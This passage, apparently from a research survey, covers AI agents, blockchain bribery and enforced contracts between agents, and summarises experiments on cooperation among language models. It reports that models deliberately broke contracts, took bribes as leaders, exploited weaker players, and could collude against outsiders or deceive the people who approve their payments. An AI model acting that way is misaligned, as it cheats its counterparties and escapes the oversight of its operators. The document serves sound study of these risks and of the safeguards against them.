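Marino and Juels concede three objections. First, blockchains are less lawless than their argument assumes, since exchanges can identify customers, stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, and users have occasionally reversed transactions. Second, developers may learn to make agents safe enough that the danger stays small. Third, agents may simply commit the same crimes that people already commit using blockchains. Marino and Juels reply to the third objection by arguing that agents can act on a far larger scale than people, make mistakes, and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them.

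The last objection is fairly strong for the contracts in earlier sections. A validator's signature has the same effect whether a person or an agent decided to sell it, and a contract that checks signatures can't detect which one did. Agents mainly change how many offers people can make and accept, and how quickly.

### When the bribee is software

Soóki-Tóth and colleagues expect validators to use programs that take bribes automatically. They propose a standard interface that these programs could use to look up the current offer. A program would accept any bribe above a set threshold.

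Automation would also lower the smallest bribe worth taking. Suppose a DAO member needs ten minutes to read an offer and sell her vote, and values her time at $20 an hour. She won't sell for less than $3.33. If her agent can do the same work for a tenth of a cent, a one-cent bribe can be worth accepting.

An agent may also be able to prove which program it is running, as a vote seller's wallet does in a dark DAO. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that cryptographic proofs of this kind could handle a model the size of GPT-2, but made it run 10 to 20 times slower. GPT-2, from 2019, is tiny by current standards, so remote attestation from an enclave is probably more practical for a large model.

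Operators may not want to reveal their agents' programs, for privacy or commercial reasons. Revealing them is also a security risk, because a briber with a copy of an agent could test thousands of offers on it to find the smallest one it would accept. An operator could instead ask a trusted third party to vouch for the program, but Sun and colleagues point out that the third party might take a bribe to lie.

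Even a genuine proof covers only the program, not the information it receives. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two cars that follow a shared random signal at a crossing. If both obey, each earns about 4.3 on average, while a car that always has priority earns 7. Its owner would therefore pay the signal's operator up to about 2.7 per crossing to rig it, and the other owner couldn't prove the fraud from a single crossing. The owner might also modify the car so that it misreads "caution" as "go", in which case it could run the promised program and still break the agreement.

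Deposits help prevent a simpler kind of disobedience. A car that receives "caution" while the other car has to stop would earn 7 instead of 6 by ignoring the signal. If it would lose a deposit of more than 1 by disobeying, it does better to obey.

Enclaves could bind an agent more completely than they bind a person. An encumbered key controls one account, and its owner can do as she likes with the rest of her money. The Fishy DAO was weak for this reason, since its members could secretly short the token before the others. An agent that ran entirely inside an enclave, along with all its accounts, could prove that it wouldn't do this or report the cartel to anyone. But the agent's owner could still do both, so the cartel would have to keep its plans secret from the owners. This is an inference from how enclaves work, and nobody seems to have built such a cartel.

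An honest operator also has more control over an AI agent than a DAO has over its human members. Unlike the DAO, the operator can read the agent's messages, test it with fake bribes and block it from signing certain transactions.

However, an operator who can change an agent at any time can also make it break its promises, so other people have less reason to rely on them. Running the agent in an enclave that the operator can't alter makes its promises more credible, but also prevents the operator from stepping in if the agent agrees to something harmful. A contract outside the enclave that controls the agent's spending could still limit the damage.

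### Experiments with enforced contracts

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, tested contracts between agents that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. The contract takes effect only if all the agents accept it. The transfers then happen automatically, so no agent can break the contract.

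Their simplest game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Under the contract, a lone defector pays the other player 1.5, so each gets −1.5. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does.

In a more complex game called Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean. Cleaning earns no reward, so selfish agents leave it to others. A contract can give an agent reward for each piece of waste it removes.

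Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups of every size reached the highest possible total reward when they could make contracts. Agents that learned separately, or could only give each other gifts, did much worse.

In the more complex games, agents sometimes settled on poor contracts before they had learned the value of better ones. The researchers therefore had them practise under randomly chosen contracts first. After this training, the groups almost always matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise the total reward. The exception was a game with two agents and so many apples that the agents hardly interfered with each other.

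These contracts raised the players' total payoff, but they needn't divide the gain fairly. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, the proposer takes the whole gain. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −2 without a contract. The proposer can offer mutual cooperation, which gives each player −1, in return for a signing fee of 1. The other player then still gets −2, while the proposer gets 0.

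Sun and colleagues cite this work as evidence that an agent can learn to propose contracts that give it nearly all the gain. They expect agents to compete for the proposer's position, perhaps by blocking other agents' messages. But the proof applies to perfectly rational players, and the main experiments report total reward rather than each agent's share, so they provide little evidence of how often trained agents reach such a lopsided split.

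Language models can negotiate contracts without special training. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, one of them in two settings, on four games in which each player is tempted to exploit the others. It compared several ways of encouraging cooperation. In the contract version, each player proposed a set of payments, the players voted on the proposals, and each could then accept or reject the winning proposal.

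| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners, with detailed records of past behaviour | 23% |
| New partners, with simpler records | 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can play on the players' behalf | 70% |
| Enforced contracts | 80% |

The players didn't share the gain equally. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, so it earned more than it would have under full cooperation, at the other players' expense. The older GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

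Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. Without contracts, the remaining cooperation almost disappeared, but with them cooperation rose to nearly 100%. They note that rejecting every contract and defecting is still an equilibrium, and warn that agents could use the same methods to collude against outsiders.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a board game in which two copies of the same model try to cross a grid of coloured squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour. Each player holds mostly chips of one colour, so the two often need each other's help. A player earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over.

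Without contracts, the players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they broke 32% of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. When a program enforced the promises, the players' total score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

The type of contract affected who benefited. On boards where only one player needed help, contracts that paid for particular moves raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. Contracts that transferred points were often much more lopsided, and in 39% of them only one player received any points from the other. A stronger player who made a take-it-or-leave-it offer came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

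Contracts also worked better when their terms were precise. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a programmed contract, and 46% with a contract written in ordinary language and interpreted by a separate model. Wyse and colleagues found that players with ordinary-language contracts often refused further trades because they thought the contract already covered what they needed. A harmful deal written in vague language might fail for the same reason.

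### Broken promises and bribed leaders

More capable models haven't removed the need for enforcement. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and suppliers under contracts that nobody enforced. In a typical contract, the customer's payments and the supplier's meal deliveries took place in alternating weeks. Each model's counterparty was a simple program that kept to the contract as long as the model did.

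The models broke their contracts in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate as a customer, usually by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. The vote buyer in the first section had the same incentive to withhold payment, and escrow would remove it here too.

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol earned on average about 6% more by cheating than a program that kept to the contract. An analysis of the models' reasoning suggested that about 94% of customers' violations were deliberate. But Sajja and colleagues had told the models only to maximise their earnings. When the researchers also told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, violations fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games.

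If agents cheat honest trading partners this often, they may be just as unreliable in a bribe. Yet *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a study of 4,320 games, found that bribes can work without enforcement. In each game, five players received 10 points a round for 15 rounds and chose how much to put into a shared fund. As in the earlier public-good games, each player had an incentive to give nothing.

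One player was the leader and could fine the others. In some games, players could also offer the leader money. The leader could take the money and still fine them, so a bribe did not guarantee leniency.

When GPT-5.6 Luna played every role, players who contributed nothing received much smaller fines if they offered a bribe.

| The leader's instructions | Average fine without a bribe offer | With a bribe offer |
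|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Also maximise the group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Put the group's earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose each point in the fund returns half a point to every player. A player who keeps her 10 points instead of contributing them gains 5. A fine of 7.7 turns this into a loss of 2.7. If she instead pays a bribe of 1 and a fine of 1.8, she gains 2.2. At these average fines, a small bribe makes it profitable again to contribute nothing.

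The result depended heavily on the model. Players using Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely offered bribes, and leaders using it didn't go easier on those who did. But these leaders sometimes imposed fines so heavy that the group lost much of what it had gained from cooperation.

Baltaji and Varshney also tried showing everyone the contributions, bribe offers and fines from earlier rounds, which often made matters worse. Allowing payments cut the GPT-5.6 Luna groups' earnings by 5.5% to 8.4% when the records were private, and by 8.4% to 20.2% when they were public. The other players could see that bribery worked, but they couldn't replace the leader. Publicity did help delegates on Arbitrum defeat blockful, because they still had votes to use against it.

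None of these experiments tests an enforced harmful contract. Baltaji and Varshney studied harmful payments that nobody enforced, while the experiments with enforced contracts had no outsider for the players to harm. A direct test could add escrow to the bribery game, so that the leader would receive the bribe only after sparing the briber. Escrow might increase bribery by removing the risk of paying for nothing, or it might make little difference, since GPT-5.6 Luna leaders were already lenient without it.

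Researchers have long expected that binding commitments would make coercion easier, as well as cooperation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Allan Dafoe and co-authors, 2020) and the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks both discuss this risk. The experiments here give only indirect evidence that commitments help with coercion, such as the success of take-it-or-leave-it offers by stronger players.

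In August 2026, the evaluation group METR found that AI agents had acted together without any enforced contract, so enforcement may matter most between agents with different owners.

### Limits on what agents can sign

Marino and Juels suggest limiting how much money an agent can hold or spend. This would stop a single agent from locking up a large deposit to back a threat or a conditional bribe. It works less well against cheap attacks. An agent with a $100 limit couldn't pay the $334 needed for a PayToAttest attack, but four such agents could contribute to the same bribe pool.

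A spending limit also doesn't stop an agent from accepting bribes. To prevent this, its operator has to restrict what it can sign. For example, the operator of an agent that votes in a DAO could let it vote from its usual account but not move tokens into an encumbered account or delegate them to a vote market.

Another safeguard is a wallet that needs a second signature from a person or a more trusted agent. Stablecoin issuers could also ask for proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan, before processing an unusual payment. Human approval suits large, rare transactions better than thousands of tiny ones, which people would soon approve without reading. Marino and Juels also warn that an agent might deceive the person who has to approve its payments.

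One proposal is to build kill switches into contracts that agents create, so that a bounty could be cancelled after the agent that created it has shut down. But like any briber, an agent would have a reason to leave the switch out, so the wallet provider would have to require it. That requirement wouldn't bind an agent that had learned to use a blockchain with its own tools.

For this reason, Marino and Juels want developers to test all agents before release, including those without wallets. The tests would check whether an agent can teach itself to make payments and create contracts, and whether it tends to set up scams or hide its transactions. Existing tests check whether agents exploit faulty contracts or fall for fraud. Developers could add a test that offers an agent a guaranteed bribe and raises the amount until the agent accepts.

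After release, wallet companies and exchanges could monitor accounts they know belong to agents and look for transaction patterns that reveal others. An agent registered under ERC-8004 would be fairly easy to follow, but someone who builds an agent to buy votes has little reason to register it.
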